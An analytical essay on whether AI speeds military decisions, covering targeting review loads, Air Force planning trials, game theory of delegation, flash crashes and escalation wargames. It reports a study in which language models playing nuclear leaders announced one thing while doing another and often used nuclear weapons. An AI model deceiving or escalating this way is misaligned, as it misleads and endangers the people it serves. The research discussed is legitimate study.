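The best figures on alerts come from power stations and refineries. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) recommends an average of 144 alarms a day, or one every ten minutes, and lists industry averages between 900 and 2,000 a day. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an "alarm flood," a rate too high for an operator to manage. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of Esso investigators who counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, about 12 a minute. Ten suspected rocket launchers in one minute would reach IChemE's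 ten-minute limit, and a launcher takes more thought than most alarms.

### Too many targets or too little time

Latency is the time one decision takes from start to finish, and volume is the number of decisions that arrive in a given period. Either can cause trouble for an army, but extra staff will fix only a volume problem.

Suppose software proposes 40 targets an hour and each needs 15 minutes of review. That makes 600 minutes of work every hour, which would take ten reviewers working without a break. Because targets arrive in clumps and some reviews run long, a team of ten would fall behind and have no slack to catch up. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and widely varying review times, the average wait before a review starts is about ten minutes with eleven reviewers, a little over three minutes with twelve, and under a minute and a half with thirteen.

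Pooling reviewers into one team also shortens the wait. In the same model, a target would wait almost nine minutes if two separate teams of six each handled half the targets, but three minutes if a single team of twelve handled them all. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) found a similar benefit for remote supervisors of self-driving cars when one team covered three counties instead of each county having its own.

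Each review still takes 15 minutes however many reviewers the army hires, so a launcher that drives off after ten minutes would escape. Splitting a review among several officers can help a little, since one can check the no-strike list while another checks the airspace, but a 12-second engagement is too short even to assign those checks.

Amoroso and colleagues similarly distinguish "inherent" from "induced" shortages of time. A missile's flight time creates an inherent shortage. Their example of an induced shortage is Israel's reported use of AI to find targets in Gaza, which anonymous Israeli sources described to the magazines +972 and Local Call. One system reportedly raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and staff felt pressure to keep up. A source who used another system, Lavender, described spending about 20 seconds on each person it marked, mainly to check that the target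 was male.

Reviewing 100 targets a day for 15 minutes each would take 25 hours, which four people could cover in eight-hour shifts. Lavender's list was much longer, and Hill and Gerras quote an officer who said that another 36,000 targets were always waiting. Reviewing that many for 15 minutes each would take 9,000 hours, or about eleven days for 100 reviewers. At 20 seconds each, it would take 200 hours. A careful review of a strike on someone's home might need much more than 15 minutes, but an army that wants one can assign more people or strike fewer targets. If the reports are accurate, the 20-second review was largely a choice about staffing and output.

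The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps has worked with Maven, the US military's AI-supported software for combining intelligence, proposing targets and planning strikes. Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), which is quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, reports that the ultimate goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If a team of 20, the size the corps used in a demonstration, divided those decisions equally and did nothing else, each soldier would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough for a routine choice of ammunition, but if every decision needed a 15-minute review, the corps would need 250 people to keep that pace.

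Hill and Gerras, who teach at the U.S. Army War College, expect overloaded officers to cheat by approving recommendations in bundles, accepting whatever the AI suggests, or changing the system's settings without permission. The officers would formally remain in the loop, but the AI would make most of the decisions. The accounts from Gaza make this plausible.

Hill and Gerras conclude that lethal AI without human intervention is "probably inevitable," but overload alone doesn't justify that conclusion. They argue that overloaded officers will find it hard to get help when everyone needs it. An army that expects this can train more reviewers before the war. It can also review fewer targets. A force with enough shells for ten strikes an hour doesn't need 40 approvals, and three reviewers could handle ten. Their argument is stronger for a sudden attack. If 100 drones arrive within a minute, there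 is no time to review them in turn, and no headquarters can keep 100 trained people ready at every ship and base.

### When the person sets the pace

All this supports the first claim for individual steps, since software can clearly calculate coordinates or pass on a report faster than people can. The second claim holds under narrower conditions. The weapon has to be within easy reach and the target already well identified, or other delays will be much longer than the officer's. The decision has to come at the end, because it can't be made in advance or while the weapon is flying. And the target has to disappear, or hit something, before a person can decide but after a machine could.

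Close defense against missiles often meets all of these conditions. The howitzer battery with a suspected launcher in the tree line is a more doubtful case. The officer's approval took only one of the strike's ten minutes, so removing the officer would make the strike about 1.1 times as fast. Software that cut the three minutes of airspace and no-strike checks to a few seconds would make it about 1.4 times as fast. The officer would still have to decide whether the truck is a decoy, and the battery could use some of the saved time for that decision instead of striking sooner.

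## How much faster decisions become at each level of war

Researchers and armed forces have tried software on decisions ranging from moves in a dogfight that lasts seconds to plans for a whole battle. The time saved varies widely, even within one experiment, because the measured saving is much larger when the program is timed than when the people using it are timed.

### Dogfights

In August 2020, DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then won all five simulated fights against an experienced US Air Force F-16 pilot wearing a virtual-reality headset.

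The rules suited Heron's program. The fights were one against one, at close range, with guns only. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, so it never had to find the other aircraft or determine whether it was hostile. The program also often fired head-on as the two aircraft approached each other. Air Force training rules forbid that because the aircraft could collide, but losing a simulated aircraft does no real harm.

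Quick reactions explain only part of the score. A program can correct its aim many times a second, while a pilot needs at least a fifth of a second to respond. But an F-16 takes roughly 20 seconds to fly a full circle, so half a second saved on one reaction is less than 3 percent of the time that turn takes. The half-seconds can add up over many changes of maneuver, as they did for the F-86 pilots in Korea, but the 5–0 result doesn't show how much came from speed and how much from better aim and perfect information.

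Chinese pilots had a similar experience in a simulator. According to the defense publisher Janes, a pilot named Fang, who had won an air combat competition, beat an AI opponent at first, but the AI learned from the fights until Fang could no longer beat it. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (2026) cites Paul Scharre's view that such programs have "superhuman capability," partly because they can fly maneuvers that a human body could not withstand. An aircraft can fly such maneuvers only without a pilot on board.

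DARPA and the Air Force next put such programs into a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software could fly it. It made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code during that period. In September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against a piloted F-16, starting from defensive positions, then offensive ones and finally nose to nose, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. This time the software had to obey the training rules. Safety pilots were on board, and DARPA reported that they never had to take over during the dogfights. Officials did not announce who won, so the flights provide almost no evidence about how much faster or better software fights, though they are good evidence that it can fly a close fight safely.

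Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while software flew it. In July 2026, after leaving office, he compared machines with human operators and advised, "Let the AI do it," as Stassis reported in *'Let the AI do it'* (2026). His advice is a reasonable reading of the tests for maneuvering in a close fight, but the tests did not cover the decision to start the fight.

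In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested software for long-range combat, in which pilots fire missiles at opponents they cannot see. Helsing's software flew a Gripen E fighter and told the pilot when to shoot, but the pilot still fired the weapons. A long-range missile can take a minute or more to arrive, so the second a pilot takes to fire matters less than in a gunfight. Pilots also have to be willing to use the software. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* (2025) describes a DARPA test of AI assistants in fighter cockpits in which one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

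### Plans in eight seconds

Air battle managers decide which aircraft, ship or missile battery should deal with which target. This work falls between the tactical and operational levels, and it is the subject of the US Air Force's best-known tests of AI planning, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). At each event, several software teams get about two weeks to build a tool, and battle managers try it in a simulated battle. Each of the early events covered one kind of decision. The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 kinds of decision, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025).

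The Air Force said that battle managers at the first event, in April 2025, made decisions seven times as fast with the new software, Breaking Defense reported. They had worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the software, according to ExecutiveGov. People usually do better the second time they face a problem, so practice may account for some of the gain.

The second event, in July 2025, produced three very different figures for how much faster the software was than people. Major General Robert Claude said people came up with three plans in about 16 minutes and the software came up with ten in about eight seconds, which is about 120 times as fast. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared the time per plan and got a factor of 400. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, told DefenseScoop that the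 machines made recommendations 16 times as fast. Nobody has publicly reconciled these figures. Perhaps the smallest one includes more of the time people spend reading the task, reviewing the options and choosing one.

The officers also described the plans' quality differently. Ohlund said the software made errors about as often as people did. Claude said some of its plans would not have worked, and gave The War Zone the example of one that sent an infrared-guided weapon at a target under cloud. Both could be right, since people make mistakes too. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force's own account, that one change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent.

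Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each option would need 50 minutes to review the options for one problem. If 70 percent of the options were valid, 90 of the 300 would be faulty. In practice, the software ranks the options and people look at only the top few, so the ranking determines much of the decision before anyone sees the options.

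The third event, later in 2025, had the most impressive results. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48 percent of those plans were workable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were workable. Ohlund said the team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output). Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with the subtle errors in earlier Air Force tests.

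That comparison is between the best of seven teams' tools and a typical human performance, and the Air Force did not publish figures for the other six. The simulation also could not fully include weather, which had caused trouble at the previous event, so people added closed airfields and delays by hand. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the plans "about 80% solutions" that gave crews a good place to start. Even so, people took 19 minutes and got more than half of their plans wrong, which is evidence against assuming that slower planning is more careful.

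In May 2026 the Air Force joined three tools into one sequence. The first sorted incoming reports, the second matched weapons and other capabilities to the problem, and the third wrote plans. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had taken 50 minutes to an hour to finish one task, and that with the software they finished five or six in that time, or about one every ten minutes (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). This is one officer's impression, and the team had also had a week to practice, but a five- or sixfold speedup of a whole job is probably a better guide to a working command post than a 400-fold speedup of one step. As Amdahl's law would predict, people probably account for nearly all of the remaining ten minutes.

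In another event in 2026, the rules of engagement changed during the scenario and the problems had no perfect answer. Battle managers had to weigh trade-offs and act before the situation forced them to, Ohlund says in the Air Force's account (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*). These conditions are much closer to what a commander faces in a war. But the account doesn't include planning times or the share of plans that were workable, the two figures that made the 2025 results persuasive.

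### From a battalion staff to the air campaign

China's best-known recent test also concerns a fairly low level of command, the battalion, which usually has several hundred soldiers. In March 2026, Bo Huang and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology published a paper in *Command Control and Simulation* about an AI staff assistant for battalions. The assistant used language models to sort battlefield reports, point out dangers and list what the commander still didn't know. Huang's team compared it with five military experts, with an average of 12 years of service, in a simulated landing on a defended beach.

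The main reported result was a 43 percent gain in speed, but news accounts disagree about the baseline. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) says the assistant let the command team act 43 percent faster "than before." The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* says it made decisions 43 percent faster than experienced commanders. The first figure would describe people working with the assistant, and the second the assistant working in their place. The percentage is also ambiguous. A 100-minute job would take 57 minutes if the time fell by 43 percent, but about 70 if the rate of work rose by 43 percent.

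The other widely quoted figure, accuracy above 90 percent, measures how well relevant information was recalled and picked out, sometimes while electronic jamming disrupted communications. An assistant that remembers every report could be very useful to a tired staff, but the figure doesn't measure whether the landing force made better decisions. The comparison group was also small, with five experts in one scenario.

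An American brigade, which is several times the size of a battalion, found AI most helpful with paperwork. Officers writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point describe five planning tasks that took a lot of clerical labor and little judgment. In one, software pulled the tasks, limits and deadlines from the division headquarters' order. Within an hour, the staff had checked the results and sent their battalions a complete warning order, which tells units to start preparing.

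The best available evidence for the operational level itself is an estimate. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined which parts of the cycle that produces the daily air tasking order AI could speed up, given tools that mostly do not exist yet. In the standard 72-hour cycle, senior officers spend the first 12 hours setting objectives. Over the next 48, staff choose targets, match weapons to them, allocate aircraft and write the orders, with some stages overlapping. The orders go out 12 hours before the first flights so that squadrons have time to prepare.

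Allocation is the part that suits software best. Planners have to fit aircraft, crews, weapons and refueling tankers into one schedule. This now takes 12 to 18 hours, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think it could take only a few, including time for people to review and revise the result. Writing the orders now takes six hours and could take only as long as someone needs to check them. Both would leave the choice of weapons and the detailed planning of each mission to experienced people, and have software gather the facts.

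If allocation fell from 15 hours to three and order-writing from six to one, the 72-hour cycle would take 55 hours, making it about 1.3 times as fast. Faster work on the target list would save more time. But even if software did all 48 hours of staff work instantly, the 12 hours for objectives and the 12 for the squadrons would remain, so the cycle could be at most three times as fast. An air force could also shorten those two periods, but not with better planning software.

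The larger benefit may come from being able to change a plan late. The target list normally closes 36 hours before the flights, because one new mission can take an aircraft from a second mission and a tanker from a third. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks, the American commander, was repeatedly frustrated by waits of three or four days to hit a couple of dozen known targets that had suddenly become urgent. One of the two authors saw this happen. Software that could work out all the resulting changes might get such targets into the next day's plan, so that fewer aircraft would fly against targets that no longer mattered. That would improve tempo even if the cycle stayed at 72 hours.

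Some of AI's most striking results are savings in labor. With Maven, 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps did the targeting work that had needed 2,000 in 2003. A headquarters can use such a saving to decide faster, or it can keep the old deadline and examine more options. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make the same point about planning ammunition deliveries, which software might do in minutes. They also warn that commanders may see how fast the software works and allow too little time for the judgments people still have to make.

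### Why governments decide slowly

When governments make strategic decisions, they spend much of the time waiting for other people. One example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, whose timetable historians know well. President John F. Kennedy learned on October 16 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He announced a naval blockade on October 22, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles on October 28.

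Kennedy and his advisers spent much of the first week of the Cuban missile crisis deciding what they wanted to achieve. Several of them favored air strikes at first. But air strikes, an invasion and a blockade served different aims, which included destroying the missiles, overthrowing Fidel Castro and making Khrushchev take the weapons home. A planning program could not have ranked these options until the president and his advisers had agreed on an aim.

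They also needed allies and a legal case. A blockade is an act of war in international law, so the administration called this one a "quarantine" and asked the Organization of American States to support it. The members voted in favor on October 23. A computer could have drafted the resolution in seconds, but the other governments would still have had to decide how to vote.

The United States then had to wait for the Soviet response. Khrushchev sent a private letter on October 26, offering to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that American missiles leave Turkey as well. The first letter took many hours to reach Washington. Modern communications and translation software would have cut most of that time, but they could not have made Khrushchev decide sooner. Kennedy also delayed on purpose when he let a Soviet tanker, the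 *Bucharest*, through the blockade on October 25, partly to give Khrushchev more time to think.

Researchers have begun to test how language models make such decisions. In 2025 a team at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave several models 400 foreign-policy scenarios and asked them to choose among possible responses. Some models recommended force much more readily than others. The test measured which responses the models tended to choose, but not how they would manage a crisis, because no opponent replied to their choices.

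In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, they could announce one thing and do another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model surrendered. OpenAI's model was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. If that also happens outside games, a shorter decision cycle could change what a model recommends. But 21 games is a small sample, and these leaders had no cabinets, allies or voters to answer to. Nothing real was at stake, which may have made nuclear use more likely.

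*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models on a real war that began after their training had ended. Its researchers picked 11 turning points from the war's early stages, including military strikes, retaliation and the arrival of new participants. At each one, they gave the models only the news published up to then and asked them to reason about what was happening. This is a fairer test of judgment under uncertainty than a historical crisis whose ending the models already know. But the models' answers had no effect on the war. None of these three studies measured whether a government with such a model would reach a decision sooner.

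### How speed at one level crowds another

A quick decision at one level of war can take up a great deal of time at another. On October 27, 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without approval from Moscow, killing its pilot. Leaders on both sides then had to deal with the strategic results of this tactical decision. Kennedy's advisers had already planned to bomb an anti-aircraft site if this happened. Kennedy held back, but he and his advisers now had to handle a death and a demand for retaliation in the middle of their negotiations with Khrushchev.

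The Lowy Institute describes an alternative version of the Cuban missile crisis by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, in which the blockading ships carry autonomous weapons that fire on any Soviet ship that crosses the line. In theory this might deter Moscow more strongly, since the Soviets would know that crossing meant a fight. But Khrushchev might have thought the Americans were bluffing, and the weapons could have fired on the *Bucharest*, a tanker Kennedy chose to let through. Automating the decision to fire would have saved the navy a few seconds but deprived Kennedy of the days he used to reach a settlement.

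Decisions can also crowd a commander's time without a crisis. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that battle managers have no authority to order a space or cyber operation, so they prepare options for a general who does. If software lets them prepare five times as many options, a general who had 12 minutes for each would have less than two and a half.

Faster planning at headquarters can also strain the units below it. If a headquarters could rewrite its air plan every three hours, a squadron that needed 12 hours to load its aircraft and brief its crews might get four versions before takeoff. Ground crews would remove weapons they had just fitted, and pilots would study targets they would never attack. A sensible headquarters would change the plan less often than its software allowed.

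### Does delegation spread upward?

Machines seem to be taking over particular kinds of work at several levels of command at once. The fifth claim of the hyperwar thesis, that delegation spreads from tactical to operational decisions, suggests instead that they will move up one level at a time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software is ideal for scheduling hundreds of flights, which is operational work, but they would leave people to choose the weapon for a single bunker, a much smaller decision. The DASH results give some reason to think they are too cautious about the bunker, because tools that programmers wrote in two weeks already matched weapons to targets about as accurately as people did.

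Speed is a weak reason to let machines run a campaign. Even if all the staff work on an air tasking order were instant, the cycle would still last 24 hours. A general who spent half an hour reviewing and changing the plan would lengthen the cycle by about 2 percent. A destroyer crew with 12 seconds to stop a missile has no time for such a review. Some operational decisions are more urgent than an air tasking order, such as whether to send reserves to a collapsing front, but the reserves usually need hours or days to get there.

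The quality of a program's plans could be a stronger reason than speed to defer to it. If 97 percent of its campaign plans worked and only 48 percent of the staff's did, a commander who overruled it would often make things worse. Commanders might then approve whatever plan it ranked first, even if they had a whole day to think. Machines would then make most operational decisions, much as Allen and Husain expected, but the war would still move only as fast as its aircraft and crews.

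The DASH figures fall far short of proving that this will happen, because a plan that looks workable in a simulation may fail against an enemy who adapts to it. The tools also only made recommendations, and people chose among them. A fairer test of the fifth claim would put a headquarters run entirely by software against one where people used the same software as an adviser, over several simulated weeks of fighting. If the advised commanders kept losing because they took time to decide, that would be the first good evidence for the claim.

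## Why rivals might delegate decisions they would rather keep

An army could hand decisions to machines without good evidence that this works, simply because it expects its enemy to do the same. In March 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would let machines decide only where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he added that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete. Altmann and Sauer cite this remark in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), which argues for a ban on autonomous weapons.

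Work's worry combines two of the five claims in the hyperwar thesis, that the faster side wins and that rivalry therefore forces armies to delegate decisions.

### A game for two armies

Suppose two armies each decide, before a war, whether to keep human approval of strikes or let software approve them. In the table, a higher score means a better result for that army. The scores are illustrative.

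| | B keeps human approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human approval** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| **A delegates** | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

If B keeps human approval, A scores 3 by doing the same and 4 by delegating. If B delegates, A scores 1 by keeping approval and 2 by delegating. A does better by delegating in both cases, which makes delegation its dominant strategy. B reasons the same way, so both armies delegate and score 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have scored by keeping human approval. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise of restraint doesn't solve it, because each army gains by breaking the promise.

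Mutual delegation scores lower than mutual restraint because of a risk that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) describes. If machines ran the fighting, people might lose control of escalation and find it much harder to end the war, even if competition had made delegation seem necessary.

Now suppose the software sometimes shoots at the wrong aircraft or starts a fight nobody wanted, and these accidents cut the lone delegator's score from 4 to 2. If B keeps human approval, A now prefers to keep it, because 3 beats 2. If B delegates, A still prefers to delegate. Mutual restraint and mutual delegation are both stable, so A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. With these scores, A should keep human approval if it thinks B is more likely than not to keep it. If accidents cut the lone delegator's score only to 2.5, A would need to be more than two-thirds sure that B would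 keep human approval. If the score stayed above 3, A would delegate even if it were certain that B would not.

In this version, each army still scores 2 when both delegate, which is probably too high, since accidents may be worst when two automated forces meet. If that score fell to 0, each army would do better to keep human approval whatever the other did. Rivalry alone therefore doesn't force armies to delegate. The result depends on the scores, which rest on assumptions about war.

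### What the argument needs

The first game assumes that speed decides the outcome. Otherwise, an army would gain little by being the only side to delegate. The assumption is plausible for a destroyer with 12 seconds to stop a missile, but for the howitzer battery with a launcher in the tree line, removing the officer made the strike only about 1.1 times as fast. The battery's score for being the only side to delegate might therefore be barely above 3, and a small risk of accidents would be enough to make restraint the better choice.

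The lead also has to last. Altmann and Sauer doubt that it would, because autonomy is mostly software, which engineers can easily copy and hackers can steal. Suppose the armies get the scores in the table every month of a ten-month war, and A delegates at the start while B catches up some months later. A scores 4 a month until B catches up and 2 a month afterwards, compared with 3 a month throughout under mutual restraint. A comes out ahead only if its lead lasts more than five months. In a war that ends within a week, a four-day lead would be enough, so it is much safer to assume that the lead will last long enough in short wars.

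Rivals who would rather keep decisions in human hands might still delegate them because they cannot easily verify each other's restraint. From the outside, an autonomous weapon can look exactly like a remotely controlled one. Altmann and Sauer write that the difference may be little more than a checkbox on a screen. No government would let a rival inspect its weapons software, and even if one did, it could change the software back within minutes of the inspection. Altmann and Sauer suggest "glass boxes," secure records of the data that pass between a weapon and its operators, which an international body could examine after a suspected violation. The records might deter violations by a government that expects to answer for its conduct later, but a government could not consult its rival's records in the middle of a crisis.

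The same checkbox weakens the case for delegating early. A navy that can switch to automatic fire in a moment can keep requiring human approval until it sees that the enemy has stopped requiring it, provided the navy has tested the software and can survive the first attack.

Some precautions are worth taking even without assurance that a rival will do the same. Breaking Defense (2024) reported on a CNAS and Hoover Institution tabletop game about collisions between uncrewed craft. The experts who played it concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China rejected or broke them.

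An army that expects to survive being slower has less reason to delegate when its rival does. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, applies this idea to nuclear weapons, arguing that a government is less likely to take dangerous risks with AI the more confident it is in its second-strike forces, those that could survive a nuclear attack and retaliate. Horowitz concedes that there is not yet enough evidence to test this, because the use of AI in nuclear forces is at an early stage. In the game, an army scores 1 when only its rival delegates and 2 when both do. Second-strike forces would raise the 1, and if it rose to 2.5, the army would rather keep human approval than delegate too.

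The last condition is that errors do little harm, which Paul Scharre disputes in CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. Thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way, but a whole fleet of weapons running the same program might. If 1,000 officers each had a 1 percent chance of firing at the wrong target, they would make ten mistakes on average. If 1,000 weapons ran a program with a 0.5 percent chance of a flaw that made them all fire at the wrong target, they would average only five. They would make no mistakes 199 times out of 200, and 1,000 the other time. An army that looked only at the average would choose the program.

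A weapon that needs human approval to fire can still hit the wrong target. On March 24, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its crew. The Patriot's software had wrongly classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The system for identifying friendly aircraft also failed to recognize the Tornado, a weakness already seen in many exercises. The battery needed an operator's approval to fire, and the operator gave it. Requiring approval does at least limit how many wrong shots a battery can take before someone notices.

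### How automated forces could start a fight by accident

Scharre relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents." In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that its designers did not foresee. If the parts are "tightly coupled," one failure causes the next before people can step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, several automatic safety systems started within 13 seconds of the first failure. The operators needed eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. They still had enough time to prevent any deaths.

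Two hostile forces would be harder to understand than a power station, because neither army can see how the other's half of the combined system works. Altmann and Sauer imagine a crisis in which two swarms are close together. Each swarm's software has a split second to react to signs of an attack, by dodging or possibly by shooting first, because a swarm that waits may not survive. One program mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame and orders a sudden maneuver. The other takes the maneuver for an attack and opens fire. Neither army could have rehearsed this without a copy of the other's software.

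Both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War. Sunlight reflected off clouds caused one, and training tapes accidentally loaded into a warning system caused another. People checked the warnings and found the mistakes. They had 10 to 30 minutes to check a warning of ballistic missiles, and hours to check a warning of bombers.

Two programs that respond to each other can escalate without either one malfunctioning. In April 2011, two Amazon sellers were using software that set their prices in response to each other's, and within weeks an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and one of the sellers eventually stepped in. A military version might be two programs that each launch a fifth more drones than they detect on the other side, a rule that would look like reasonable caution to the officer who approved it. Starting from ten drones,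 this rule would require more than 2,000 after 30 rounds.

Machine speed could also give governments a reason to start a war deliberately. In a talk introduced in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, Horowitz asked how autonomous weapons would affect arms races and stability in a crisis. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, he points out that a country fighting at machine speed can lose faster as well as win faster. A government that fears losing within hours may decide to strike first.

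RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) used a game-theoretic model of major powers confronting each other over a third country and found that autonomous weapons might make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, lowering the economic costs or raising the political benefits, though none of these effects was certain. People would have chosen to fight such a war, so requiring an officer to approve each strike would not have prevented it.

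### RAND's wargame

The best-known attempt to play out accidental escalation is a wargame by RAND, an American research organization. *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), whose lead author is Yuna Wong, describes the game's setting, a future in which China dominates East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance it, and all sides have AI and autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed would lead to escalation that was just as fast. In the game, China left many decisions to AI but kept people aboard many of its ships and submarines. The United States and Japan mostly had people make the decisions and put machines at the front.

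According to a move-by-move account of the wargame from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan, the Americans and Japanese held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defenses to fully automatic, and China only watched. Then China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When American and Japanese forces began hunting its submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.

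The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, damaging them and causing casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, and Wong said that the machines had escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. But in the Sasakawa account, misunderstanding mattered at least as much as speed. The one-ship blockade puzzled the Americans, and more time would not have helped them understand it. The allies decided to sink the submarine after losing an uncrewed cargo ship and several uncrewed aircraft, not as a split-second reaction. China may have thought that attacking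 uncrewed targets was a low-risk way to apply pressure, but Wong recalled that it was "a different game" once people had died.

Supporters of delegation could point to the result, since China left more to machines and kept the initiative, while the more cautious allies mostly reacted and finally withdrew. But China also lost a submarine and its crew, and the game stopped before the Americans could retaliate. RAND called the study exploratory. According to War on the Rocks, designers who want to test a hypothesis control the variables and run a game many times. RAND's game shows one way such a war could start, but it can't show how likely that is.

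### The stock market crash of May 6, 2010

In Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre warned of a "flash war", comparing it with the "flash crashes" that trading programs have caused on stock markets. The comparison is useful because investigators know, almost second by second, what happened in the most famous of these crashes.

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, a fund manager's program was selling E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of American shares. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts at first, then began selling aggressively. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders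 traded contracts back and forth with each other. By 2:45 p.m. New York time, the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

Then the price fell by more than 1 percent in about half a second, and the exchange's software stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price regained more than 40 points in three minutes. These figures come from *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy 2010). Duffy chaired the company that owned the exchange and had an obvious interest in telling senators that its safeguards had worked. But FOW, in its account of the regulators' findings, also reported that selling pressure eased after the pause.

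The pause did not protect everyone. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some individual shares, orders went to other venues that had no such rule, and shares in the consulting company Accenture briefly sold for one cent. The market-wide halt never took effect because the Dow Jones index fell just under 10 percent, and the threshold at that time of day was 20 percent. In June, regulators approved a rule to fix the gap between venues. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the rule would require every American exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes.

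Altmann and Sauer point out that in war nobody has the authority to impose such a rule. An army that paused its own drones for five seconds might give the enemy a five-second advantage. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a battlefield circuit breaker that would automatically restrict AI systems once the fighting passed a set level of intensity. An army could install one without anyone's permission, but an enemy who learned the threshold could attack hard enough to trigger it. The idea seems more promising in a crisis that both governments want to survive, especially if they have agreed on it beforehand.

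War also differs from trading in that a share can change hands in a millisecond, while a drone may take minutes to reach its target and a ship may take hours. People could use that time to call off an attack. A flash war is therefore most plausible in cyberspace, or where the two forces are already within range of each other. However, the sinking of a ship can't be reversed the way exchanges canceled some of the trades made during the crash.

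### Could delegation make a crisis safer?

Some supporters of autonomous weapons expect them to calm a crisis, because machines have no fear, stress or instinct to protect themselves and so could hold their fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. This is a good reason to send an uncrewed boat on a dangerous patrol. It isn't much of a reason to let the boat decide when to shoot, because a military that is willing to lose the boat can usually wait for a person to decide.

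Automated systems don't panic, but they can still be wrong. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly judged that the system was at fault and reported a malfunction. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position might trust the software too much to question it, or that there might be no officer at all.

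Deterrence is a better argument for delegation. Delegating retaliation to a machine removes any hope an enemy has that a president will hesitate. A semi-automatic launch system such as the Soviet Union's Perimeter could also reduce panic, because leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they are killed have less need to launch on an uncertain warning.

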